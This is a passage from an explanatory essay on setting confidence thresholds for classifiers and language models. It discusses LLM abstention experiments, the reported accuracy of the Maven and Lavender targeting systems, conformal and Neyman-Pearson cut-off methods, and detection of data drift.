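Poor estimates of their own accuracy might explain part of the models' trouble with thresholds, so Moon also supplied the probability that an answer was right. Each prompt contained the model's earlier answer, a statement that it had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and the rule. In that example, the model should give the answer under a 75 per cent threshold and withhold it under a 90 per cent one. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (applying it perfectly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. This suggests that better confidence estimates alone would not make the models follow the rule, although two of the four families seem to have given their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied number.

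Qwen3-14B did much better on this exercise, at 0.46. But even with the extra line, its abstention rate on real questions rose by only 3.4 percentage points between the 50 and 90 per cent thresholds. Passing a test of the arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a model will apply the threshold to its own answers.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead. The model gives its best answer and a score, engineers recalibrate the score on labelled questions, and the software releases the answer only if the corrected score exceeds t. Moon compared this method with the extra line in the prompt. The figures below are averages over the 12 versions, with the correction fitted on other questions from the same test set.

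| Threshold | Extra line: answered | Extra line: correct | Outside cut-off: answered | Outside cut-off: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Unlike the instruction, the outside cut-off made the system stricter as the threshold rose. At 50 per cent, it released far more useful answers than the instruction did. At 90 per cent, it released half as many answers as the instruction did, and more of them were right. The transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA showed that this advantage depends on suitable labels. For OLMo 3 7B at a 75 per cent threshold, the net score per question was −0.89 with the raw score, −0.04 after recalibration on 100 labelled questions and +0.02 after recalibration on 200. Using all 2,540 available labels raised it only to +0.04, so in this case a few hundred labels gave most of the benefit.

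Developers might instead train a model to follow the threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. The model answered 31 per cent of questions at a threshold of 50 per cent but only 17 per cent at the easier threshold of 30 per cent, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64 per cent at a threshold of 30 per cent to 27 per cent at 50 and 5 per cent at 75. But at 75 per cent it scored no better than a model that never answers.

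Both trained versions were also sensitive to wording unrelated to confidence. At the 75 per cent threshold, the first version answered about 1 per cent of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93 per cent, and the second version behaved similarly. An operator might add such a line to a request without realising that it would disable the threshold.

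## Scores in target selection: Project Maven and Lavender

Journalists have described learned classifiers in two military targeting systems, the US Project Maven and an Israeli system called Lavender. Neither government has published the scores, cut-offs or test data, so the accuracy figures below come from press reports. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### Maven's reported accuracy

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its algorithms draw boxes around what they detect, and the Maven Smart System platform shows the results on a map alongside other intelligence. Katrina Manson's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports that people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Experts told Manson that Maven's rate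 could fall as low as 30 per cent when an image contained snow or cloud, or when the object was of a new type.

York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, gives 30 per cent as the figure for snow, although Bloomberg had reported it as a low point with several possible causes. Bloomberg does not say how many images the comparison used or how it counted false alarms. Manson later told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to test the algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. The team also considered the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than people can.

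Other reported figures vary widely. During the first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, accuracy rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent in just over a week of software updates, according to a press report reposted by UAS Vision. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine in 2022 fell to between 10 and 30 per cent until the vendors retrained the algorithms on images of Russian tanks.

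### When the terrain changes

An accuracy figure is an average over the images in the test. Suppose an algorithm identifies 70 per cent of tanks in clear images and 30 per cent in snow, and three-quarters of the test images are clear. Its overall accuracy is

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent.

If four-fifths of the images in a winter campaign show snow, the same algorithm's accuracy is

0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 per cent.

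An officer who still expects 60 per cent is assuming the same mix of weather as in the test. Reporting accuracy separately for each condition would solve this, but only for conditions that the testers included. The algorithms in Ukraine also failed on tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which testers could not have predicted from a test set without such tanks.

Maven's developers responded to such failures. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development and exercises with the XVIII Airborne Corps. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on soldiers noticing the decline, and there may be no time to collect new images in the opening days of a war.

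The share of tanks an algorithm finds also does not show how many of its boxes contain tanks. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it came into use in Ukraine. If an area of 100 square kilometres held 50 tanks and the algorithm found 60 per cent of them, it would mark 30 tanks and 1,000 other things, so only about 3 per cent of its boxes would contain tanks. A higher cut-off would remove some false boxes but miss more tanks. None of these accounts gives the cut-off that Maven used.

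Even a correctly labeled box may not identify an enemy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The label "vehicle" was correct whether or not the men were fighters.

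### Maven in 2025 and 2026

Recent official statements are mostly about speed and scale. In 2024 a US general said that passing a target digitally to a firing unit had taken 743 minutes in the first exercise in 2020 and now took less than one (Army Times, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven Smart System by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). GZERO Media (2026) reports that adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the language models speed up other parts of the work and do not themselves find objects in images. She also says that Maven contributed to the US campaign against Iran,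 in which Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

None of these statements includes an error rate, though Manson partly describes accuracy for ships. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 the developers could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But she told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it to be. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray could interrupt tracking.

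Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. This is a fair response to claims that AI targeting had already been shown to be safer. Shabibi also reports an increase in civilian harm, but this does not show that Maven caused it, because the number of Maven-assisted strikes is classified and a change in the number or type of strikes could also explain the increase.

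### Lavender: the report and the reply

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024, reported that the Israeli military had used AI to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system learned from data on known operatives and rated other people from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those operatives. The features included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. According to UPI (2024), The Guardian reported that the database had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets.

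The officers said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that it was 90 per cent accurate, which led the military to approve its extensive use (summarised by Ynet). Early in the war, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male (quoted in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). Abraham's sources also said that their superiors kept demanding more targets, and that officers lowered the cut-off when too few people had a high enough rating.

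The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account. In a response published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the IDF also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

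The two sides agree that Lavender exists and holds information about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it predicts who is a militant and whether analysts really checked its results. Calling it a database doesn't settle whether it makes predictions, since a database can store ratings. Both accounts of the checking could be accurate if practice departed from the rules, because the officers described what they did and the IDF described what its directives require. However, the officers are anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

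Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that their use risked violating the laws of war.

### Why the sample does not cover a lower cut-off

The reported 90 per cent is most useful if it means precision, the share of marked people who were militants. Overall accuracy would be almost meaningless, because the great majority of people in Gaza are not militants.

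Even if the figure measures precision, it applies only to the cut-off in use when the analysts drew their sample. Suppose they checked people rated 90 or more and found that 90 per cent were members of an armed group. The invented counts below show what might happen as the cut-off falls.

| Rating band | People in band | Members | Share who are members | Precision if everyone in this band and above is marked | Non-members marked in total |
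|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| 80–89 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 75% | 500 |
| 70–79 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 53% | 1,900 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 makes the list four times as long and the number of wrongly marked people 19 times as large, even though the ratings work as intended. If a higher rating means a person is more likely to be a member, everyone added by a lower cut-off is less likely to be a member than the people already on the list. The original sample contained none of the added people, so it can't be used to estimate how much less likely they are.

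If none of the 3,000 added people were members, precision would be 900 out of 4,000, or 23 per cent. If they were as likely to be members as the first group, it would stay at 90 per cent. The original check is consistent with any precision between these figures, so analysts would have to sample the new bands to narrow the range.

Officers who lower the cut-off because they have run out of highly rated targets will be choosing from the lower bands, so even 53 per cent overstates the chance that the next person they attack is a member. If only people rated 70 to 79 remain, seven in ten of those newly attacked will not be members. By the cost rule, attacking someone with a 30 per cent chance of being a member makes sense only if wrongly killing a civilian is less than half as bad as sparing a member. This calculation leaves out relatives and neighbours, who may die even when the rating is correct.

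Under a fixed daily quota of targets, the number of available suspects therefore determines the threshold. An officer may see only a longer list, still accompanied by the reassuring figure of 90 per cent.

### What "reasonable certainty" requires

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are lawful and, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian. Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as customary law that binds all states. The Protocol does not express the required certainty as a percentage. The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from military rules of engagement, and US forces have used it to define positive identification. US policy for some counter-terrorism strikes has required "near certainty".

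No state appears to have publicly assigned a number to either phrase. RUSI infers that the IDF probably has a threshold for strikes, but an internal cut-off on a rating would not be a legal definition of certainty. The legal standards concern what a commander could reasonably believe from all the available information, of which a score is only one part.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. A classifier like the one described in the Lavender report would address only the second, so its score leaves out the uncertainty in the other two. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the category of person is lawful to attack, a 90 per cent chance that this man belongs to it, and a 90 per cent chance that he is in the building. If these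 are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77 per cent. For three equal probabilities to give 90 per cent overall, each would need to be about 96.5 per cent.

RUSI argues that giving a level of certainty as a percentage could help if users understood it, but that they would need corroborating evidence unless the figure was close to 100 per cent. Percentages would also let investigators compare what officers expected with what happened, which is hard with a phrase that one officer may take to mean 70 per cent and another 95. But people misread numbers too. The War on the Rocks essay about the soldier and the "59 per cent" alert recommends assigning "application translators" to units, soldiers trained in statistics and computing who could explain the software's output.

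A single threshold for every operation would be hard to defend. Manson says planners expect to tolerate more error in a Pacific naval war than in a city, because they imagine declaring a section of sea a war zone after giving civilian ships time to leave. A mistake there would do less harm, and the base rate would be higher, since a much larger share of the vessels in such a zone would be hostile than of the vehicles in a city. A legal minimum could still make sense if it applied to the final probability, not the score, and commanders had to set stricter limits where civilians were at risk. Governments may be reluctant to publish one, because with a 90 per cent standard they would be openly accepting that one target in ten may be unlawful.

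### Combining a commander's risk tolerance with a score

Writing at the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff argue in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that commanders would not find it intuitive to express acceptable risk as a confidence threshold. They propose giving the commander a dial for risk tolerance instead. Software would combine the dial's setting with the classifier's confidence to decide how closely people must supervise each target.

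The paper's controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In its example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule assigns each combination 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The paper's text gives 0.5 for moderate confidence with moderate tolerance. If the other three rules assigned 0, 0.5 and 1, the average would be 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so 0.5 falls between the two.

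At the maximum level, a person verifies every stage. At the moderate level, people step in when the classifier's confidence or the assessed risk of unintended harm fails a strict test. At the minimum level, software handles everything up to the final authorisation, which a human always gives. This design has an advantage over a fixed cut-off because it can direct scarce analysts to the doubtful cases, and a commander near a town can demand more checks than one in open desert.

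But Lowrance and colleagues treat softmax scores as probabilities. They acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, such as winter images after summer training, and recommend retraining. However, their controller receives no information about whether the current images are unfamiliar. Suppose the dial is at 50 and a classifier gives a detection in a snowy image a score of 90, although only half of such detections are correct. If the rule for high confidence and moderate tolerance is minimum involvement, the software will pass the target on without an analyst inspecting it. A corrected score of 50 would have sent it to an analyst.

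The dial also has no measurable meaning. A commander who sets it to 33 has not said how many wrong targets are acceptable, so nobody can later check whether the system followed the setting. A commander could instead say how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which converts directly into a probability threshold. Lowrance and colleagues had not tested their controller and left experiments on its speed and users' trust to future work.

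Their main safeguard is the final human decision. They propose the controller because AI might find thousands of targets faster than analysts can review them, and that volume would also put pressure on the officers who give final approval. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." As with the Patriot crews, such approvals make an attack safer only if the officer rejects wrong detections more often than right ones.

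## Setting a threshold from measured errors

Commanders can make a risk setting testable by stating it as an error rate, such as "no more than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft may be declared hostile". Engineers then run labelled tracks through the classifier and choose a cut-off that keeps errors within that limit. The score has to rank hostile objects above friendly ones, but it doesn't have to be a probability.

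In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public fire detectors on the same 4,306 images. With a cut-off of 0.5, one missed 17.3 per cent of the images that contained fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4 per cent. To miss no more than 5 per cent, the first needed its cut-off lowered to about 0.28 and the second to about 0.42.

### Choosing a cut-off by counting

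Sandireddy's method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past cases to limit future errors. Suppose engineers have 199 labelled fire images that the detector did not see in training. They sort the images by score and set the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score. A new fire image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, and the detector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. For n images and a maximum miss rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank α(n + 1), rounded down.

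Setting a threshold from measured errors works with any classifier, but a strict limit on one type of error can greatly increase the other. When Sandireddy tightened the limit on missed fires from 5 to 1 per cent, false alarms rose from 1–3 per cent of harmless images to 7–22 per cent. Some fires scored zero, so a cut-off low enough to catch them would also trigger an alarm for every other image.

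The limit also applies only to the overall miss rate across fire images. At the 5 per cent setting, both detectors missed more than 8 per cent of the images that showed smoke alone, which was offset by lower miss rates on easier images. Similarly, a system could meet a limit on the overall false hostile rate even if its rate was much higher for aircraft returning with damaged transponders.

For air defence, engineers would sort friendly tracks by score and put the cut-off near the top. With 999 friendly tracks and a cut-off at the highest score, the next friendly track has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. But this is an average over all the samples the engineers might have collected. In 37 per cent of samples, the cut-off would be too low, and the true rate of friendly tracks labelled hostile would exceed 1 in 1,000. In one experiment in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025),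 21 per cent of trials exceeded the target error even though the average met it.

### 2,995 tracks without an error

A commander has only one system in service, so an average over hypothetical samples gives little assurance about that system's error rate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show how to choose a cut-off that meets the limit with a stated confidence. They also tested the common practice of taking the lowest cut-off whose observed error rate meets the limit, and found that the true error rate exceeded the limit in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets.

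Suppose the true false hostile rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The probability that n independent friendly tracks produce no error is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The engineers need 2,995 friendly tracks with no errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is under 1 in 1,000. Stricter limits require proportionally more tracks.

| Limit on the false hostile rate | Friendly tracks needed, with no errors |
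|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 76,000 | about 228,000 |

The last row gives the rate Patriot would have needed to meet a 95 per cent confidence threshold in 2003, when friends outnumbered enemies 4,000 to 1.

A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test, which requires 2,995 tracks without an error. A larger test can allow some errors. With 10,000 tracks, engineers can accept up to four false hostile declarations and still have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under 1 in 1,000.

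The calculation also assumes the tracks are independent. If each flight produced ten tracks that were either all correct or all wrong, 2,995 tracks would hold only about 300 independent results, enough to support a limit of 1 in 100. Syed and Yasaei (2026) faced this problem in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, where 5,037 heart-monitor alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. They treated the alarms as independent for their main result and checked it by resampling whole recordings.

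### Which error rate to limit

If the base rate changes, a threshold that met a limit on the false hostile rate will still meet it, provided that the scores of friendly aircraft are distributed as before. The threshold may no longer meet a limit on precision, because precision depends on the base rate, as the earlier examples showed.

In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) limit the error rates for friends and enemies separately and let the system leave doubtful cases unlabelled. They calculate these rates only over the cases that receive a label. If a system labels 100 of 1,000 friendly tracks and calls one of them hostile, its error rate is 1 per cent by their measure, but only 0.1 per cent of all friendly tracks. A commander who sets a limit of 1 per cent would have to specify which rate it applies to.

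Syed and Yasaei's system silences heart-monitor alarms that it classifies as false. They set a limit of 10 per cent on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, and the observed share was 6.8 per cent. But the system silenced so many alarms that, over three training runs, it suppressed 690 of 4,323 genuine ones, or 16 per cent. The 16 per cent figure would matter more to a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm, because it measures how often a genuine alarm is silenced.

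### How SHIFT-JEV picks a cut-off

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a certified cut-off with monitoring for changes in the data. It uses open language models that, like the commercial model Jev, choose among listed options and return a probability for each. The user sets a tolerable error rate among the answers given, and the system withholds answers that fall below the cut-off.

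The first step is to build a risk score with a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer is wrong. Its inputs are the highest probability, the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities, the spread of the probabilities, the number of options, and the probability that the language model gives to replies in the right format. For the smaller language model, the researchers add a check on whether the answer changes when they reorder the options.

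They then split the labelled calibration cases in half and use the first half to train the risk model and choose up to eight candidate cut-offs. They test those candidates on the second half, starting with the strictest, which allows the fewest answers.

Each test uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate still plausible given the observed errors. Suppose the classifier answers 100 questions at a candidate threshold and gets four wrong. If its true error rate were 7.8 per cent, it would make four or fewer errors 10 per cent of the time. The upper bound at 90 per cent confidence is therefore 7.8 per cent, so the threshold passes if the maximum allowed error rate is 10 per cent.

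Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last candidate that passed. The next table uses invented counts.

| Candidate | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result at a 10 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| Middle | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | Pass, and used |
| Most permissive | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% | Fail, so testing stops |

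Stopping at the first failure matters because each test has up to a 10 per cent chance of passing a bad cut-off. If the researchers tested all eight and kept any that passed, they would have several chances to accept a bad one. If they test in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, they can accept a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, so the total risk is at most 10 per cent. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any order that engineers fix before looking at the test data.

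If the strictest candidate is tested first, too few questions may be answered at that threshold to prove anything. Even if 20 were answered, all correctly, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 10.9 per cent and testing would stop at once. In Syed and Yasaei's study, testing in this order would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs, because the strictest cut-off silenced no alarms. They instead tested all 885 combinations of settings and required stronger evidence for each. Supporting a 5 per cent limit takes 59 silenced alarms with no errors when one candidate is tested, but 191 when 885 are tested.

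To respond to drift, SHIFT-JEV's last step compares each input with stored examples of familiar data. If the input is too far from all of them, or if an alarm has signalled a change in the stream, the system uses the stricter of two cut-offs, one certified on familiar data and the other on two practice datasets chosen to be different.

### Results on shifted data

Saeed and colleagues tested models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on nine shifted datasets, including bank customers' requests, exam questions and reworded options. They trained each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model. The table shows results for a 10 per cent error limit. "Over limit" is the number of tests in which the error rate among the answers exceeded 10 per cent.

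| Method | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: wrong | 0.6B: over limit | 4B: answered | 4B: wrong | 4B: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified cut-off | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Simpler risk score, one certified cut-off | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |
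| SHIFT-JEV, stricter cut-off for every input | 33% | 5.8% | 3 | 53% | 3.8% | 2 |

The learned risk score helped a lot with the smaller model. Applying a stricter cut-off to unfamiliar inputs added little. Applying it to all inputs worked best, though the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results.

The certificate covers new cases that resemble the calibration cases. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so the counts in the table only show what happened on these datasets. With a 5 per cent limit, the system certified no cut-off in five of six runs even on familiar data, because about 400 test cases were too few. It answered nothing in those runs, so it was useless even though it made no errors.

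The researchers also removed the correct option from some questions, so every remaining answer was wrong. This resembles showing a classifier an object of a type it was never trained to recognise. SHIFT-JEV withheld its answer only about 40 per cent of the time, and for the larger model the figure ranged from 14 to 72 per cent between training runs. A certified error rate on known types of aircraft is therefore weak evidence of how a system will treat an unknown type.

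Conformal prediction sets did badly because they limit errors as a share of all cases, not of the cases where the system declares a label. Each set contains every label that the evidence has not ruled out, and the system answers only if one label remains. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tracks get the set "friendly or hostile", which is always right, and the other 100 get a single label that is wrong half the time. The sets contain the true label in 95 per cent of cases, but half of the declared labels are wrong. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) makes the same distinction for cyber-attack alerts, where the conformal cut-off limits wrong labels as a share of all alerts, not of the alerts that receive a label.

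### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Conformal methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. A change of season, sensor or enemy breaks this assumption. If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can restore the limit on errors by weighting each calibration case by how common its kind of input is now relative to before.

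Suppose 900 of 1,000 friendly calibration tracks came from clear weather and 100 from fog. At the current cut-off, the classifier labels 0.5 per cent of the clear-weather tracks and 5 per cent of the fog tracks hostile, or 0.95 per cent overall. If half of all flights now take place in fog, the false hostile rate rises to 2.75 per cent. Engineers can give each fog track a weight of 5 and each clear-weather track a weight of 0.56, then raise the cut-off until the weighted rate falls below 1 per cent. The weighted estimate is less precise, equivalent to one from only about 360 equally weighted tracks.

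Weighting works only if the calibration data include fog, a friendly aircraft in fog produces the same scores as before, and engineers know how common fog has become. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee assumes exact weights, but in practice people estimate them. For gradual drift that nobody can describe, engineers can give recent cases more weight, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. The error limit then loosens by an amount that depends on how different the older cases are.

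Online conformal methods adjust the cut-off after each case whose true label becomes known. With a limit of one false hostile declaration per 1,000 friendly tracks, the system might raise the cut-off by 0.999 of a small step after each such error and lower it by 0.001 of a step after each friendly track it handles correctly. These adjustments balance when the error rate equals the limit, so the long-run rate tends towards the limit even if the data keep changing. This suits a spam filter, which makes many mistakes that do little harm. In air defence, the cut-off would rise only after the system had endangered a friendly aircraft, and the war might end before the error rate came close to the limit.

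### Where a selective classifier falls short

A cut-off determines how many cases a classifier answers, but it can't make the classifier better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above its wrong ones. An ideal classifier that is right on 80 per cent of cases could answer that 80 per cent without error. If it had to answer 90 per cent, it would be right on 80 out of every 90, or 89 per cent. Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall of real classifiers from this ideal into five parts.

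| Source of the gap | Air defence example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous inputs | A friend and an enemy give the same sensor readings | A different kind of sensor |
| Limited model | The classifier is too simple to use a difference that the sensors record | A more capable model |
| Poor ranking | Some wrong labels get higher scores than right ones | Ensembles, or a separate model trained to predict errors |
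| Small samples | The test set has too few tracks | More labelled cases |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Friendly forces adopt a new aircraft | Training and testing on the new conditions |

The parts add up to an upper limit on the gap, and they can interact. For example, a more capable model may also rank its answers better. The division is therefore more useful for finding ways to narrow the gap than for measuring exactly how much each part contributes. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs, temperature scaling made the scores more accurate as probabilities but hardly narrowed the gap, while ensembles narrowed it most. Stronger image corruption widened the gap, as did applying a cancer detector to images from another hospital.

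If the gap is large enough, no cut-off is usable. Saeed and colleagues tested their smaller model on bank requests and financial tweets. Even among the 5 per cent of answers in which it was most confident, 30 to 60 per cent were wrong. Under a 10 per cent error limit, such a system could safely answer almost nothing.

### Test data before a war

Measuring the false hostile rate requires only friendly tracks, which are much easier to collect in peacetime than hostile ones. An air force knows the identity of its own aircraft and can record thousands of flights. But in peacetime, aircraft seldom return damaged, off course or with a failed transponder, and these are the flights a classifier is most likely to get wrong in wartime. Testers can imitate some of these conditions by switching off transponders and flying unusual approaches, but they still have to guess how common each condition will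 be in wartime.

Hostile examples are harder to obtain. Tong and colleagues faced a similar shortage in applying their method to forecasts of mass killings, with only 60 positive cases among 6,365 observations. If half of those 60 go into training, the other 30 are too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 9.5 per cent, even if the classifier catches them all. An air force with recordings of 30 enemy flights would face the same limit. Simulators and exercises can supply more examples, but the result then depends on how well they imitate the enemy.

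Once the war begins, the enemy may change tactics in response to the system. If only the enemy's behaviour changes, the false hostile rate stays the same, because it depends only on friendly tracks. But suppose enemy pilots copy friendly flight profiles and the share of them that the system catches falls from 80 to 20 per cent. If one object in 100 is hostile and the false hostile rate is 0.1 per cent, precision falls from 89 to 67 per cent. The enemy can also change how friends look, for instance by jamming IFF, and then the limit on the false hostile rate no longer holds.

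*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in both classes. Its procedure uses older data when they are informative about the new conditions and otherwise avoids relying on them. With this procedure, an air force could avoid discarding all its peacetime recordings, but it would still need some labelled tracks from the war.

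### Keeping the cut-off up to date

If only the base rate has changed, engineers can estimate the new one without labels. Besides the repeated correction of Saerens and colleagues, they can use a simple count. Let b be the share of objects that are hostile. Then

share declared hostile = b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false hostile rate.

Suppose the system catches 80 per cent of enemies, has a false hostile rate of 0.1 per cent and declares 90 of 10,000 objects hostile. Solving for b gives a base rate of 1 per cent, so 89 per cent of the declared objects should be hostile.

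The estimate is badly wrong if the sensors have changed too. A fault that raised the false hostile rate to 0.9 per cent would also produce 90 hostile declarations, with no enemies present. The formula would still give a base rate of 1 per cent, and the crew would mistake an equipment fault for the start of an attack. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) treats adapting a classifier to new data as infeasible without specific assumptions about what has changed.

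Drift alarms can warn of such problems. One common type, CUSUM, adds up how far a measurement exceeds its normal level and sounds an alarm when the total gets too high. CUSUM detected at least 97 per cent of complete changes of subject, within 13 cases on average, when applied to SHIFT-JEV's risk score or to the distance from familiar data. It almost never detected a change in the proportions of the correct labels, because each input still looked familiar. A test that counted the predicted labels over 50 cases detected 95 to 99 per cent of those changes.

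That test also gave false alarms in 6 per cent of unchanged streams for the smaller model and 10 per cent for the larger, although the researchers had set its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. If one stream in 50 had changed, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in six was real. A system that responds to a false alarm by switching to a stricter cut-off will miss more enemies.

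Switching did not always help, even when the change was real. After a shift to exam questions, 44 per cent of streams exceeded the 10 per cent error limit with SHIFT-JEV's smaller model, compared with 98 per cent for the simpler risk score without switching. With the larger model, 84 per cent still exceeded it. On a dataset where half the requests fitted none of the listed topics, the smaller model did worse with switching, with 38 per cent of streams over the limit compared with 20 per cent without it.

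In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) try to raise an alarm only for changes in the data that cause errors. Their monitor briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on new, unlabelled cases while still getting labelled reference cases right. If the model can do both easily, the new cases are probably unfamiliar in a way that causes errors. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and had fewer false alarms from harmless ones. Their proof that the method will detect a shift covers only extreme changes, and the proof's conditions did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked.

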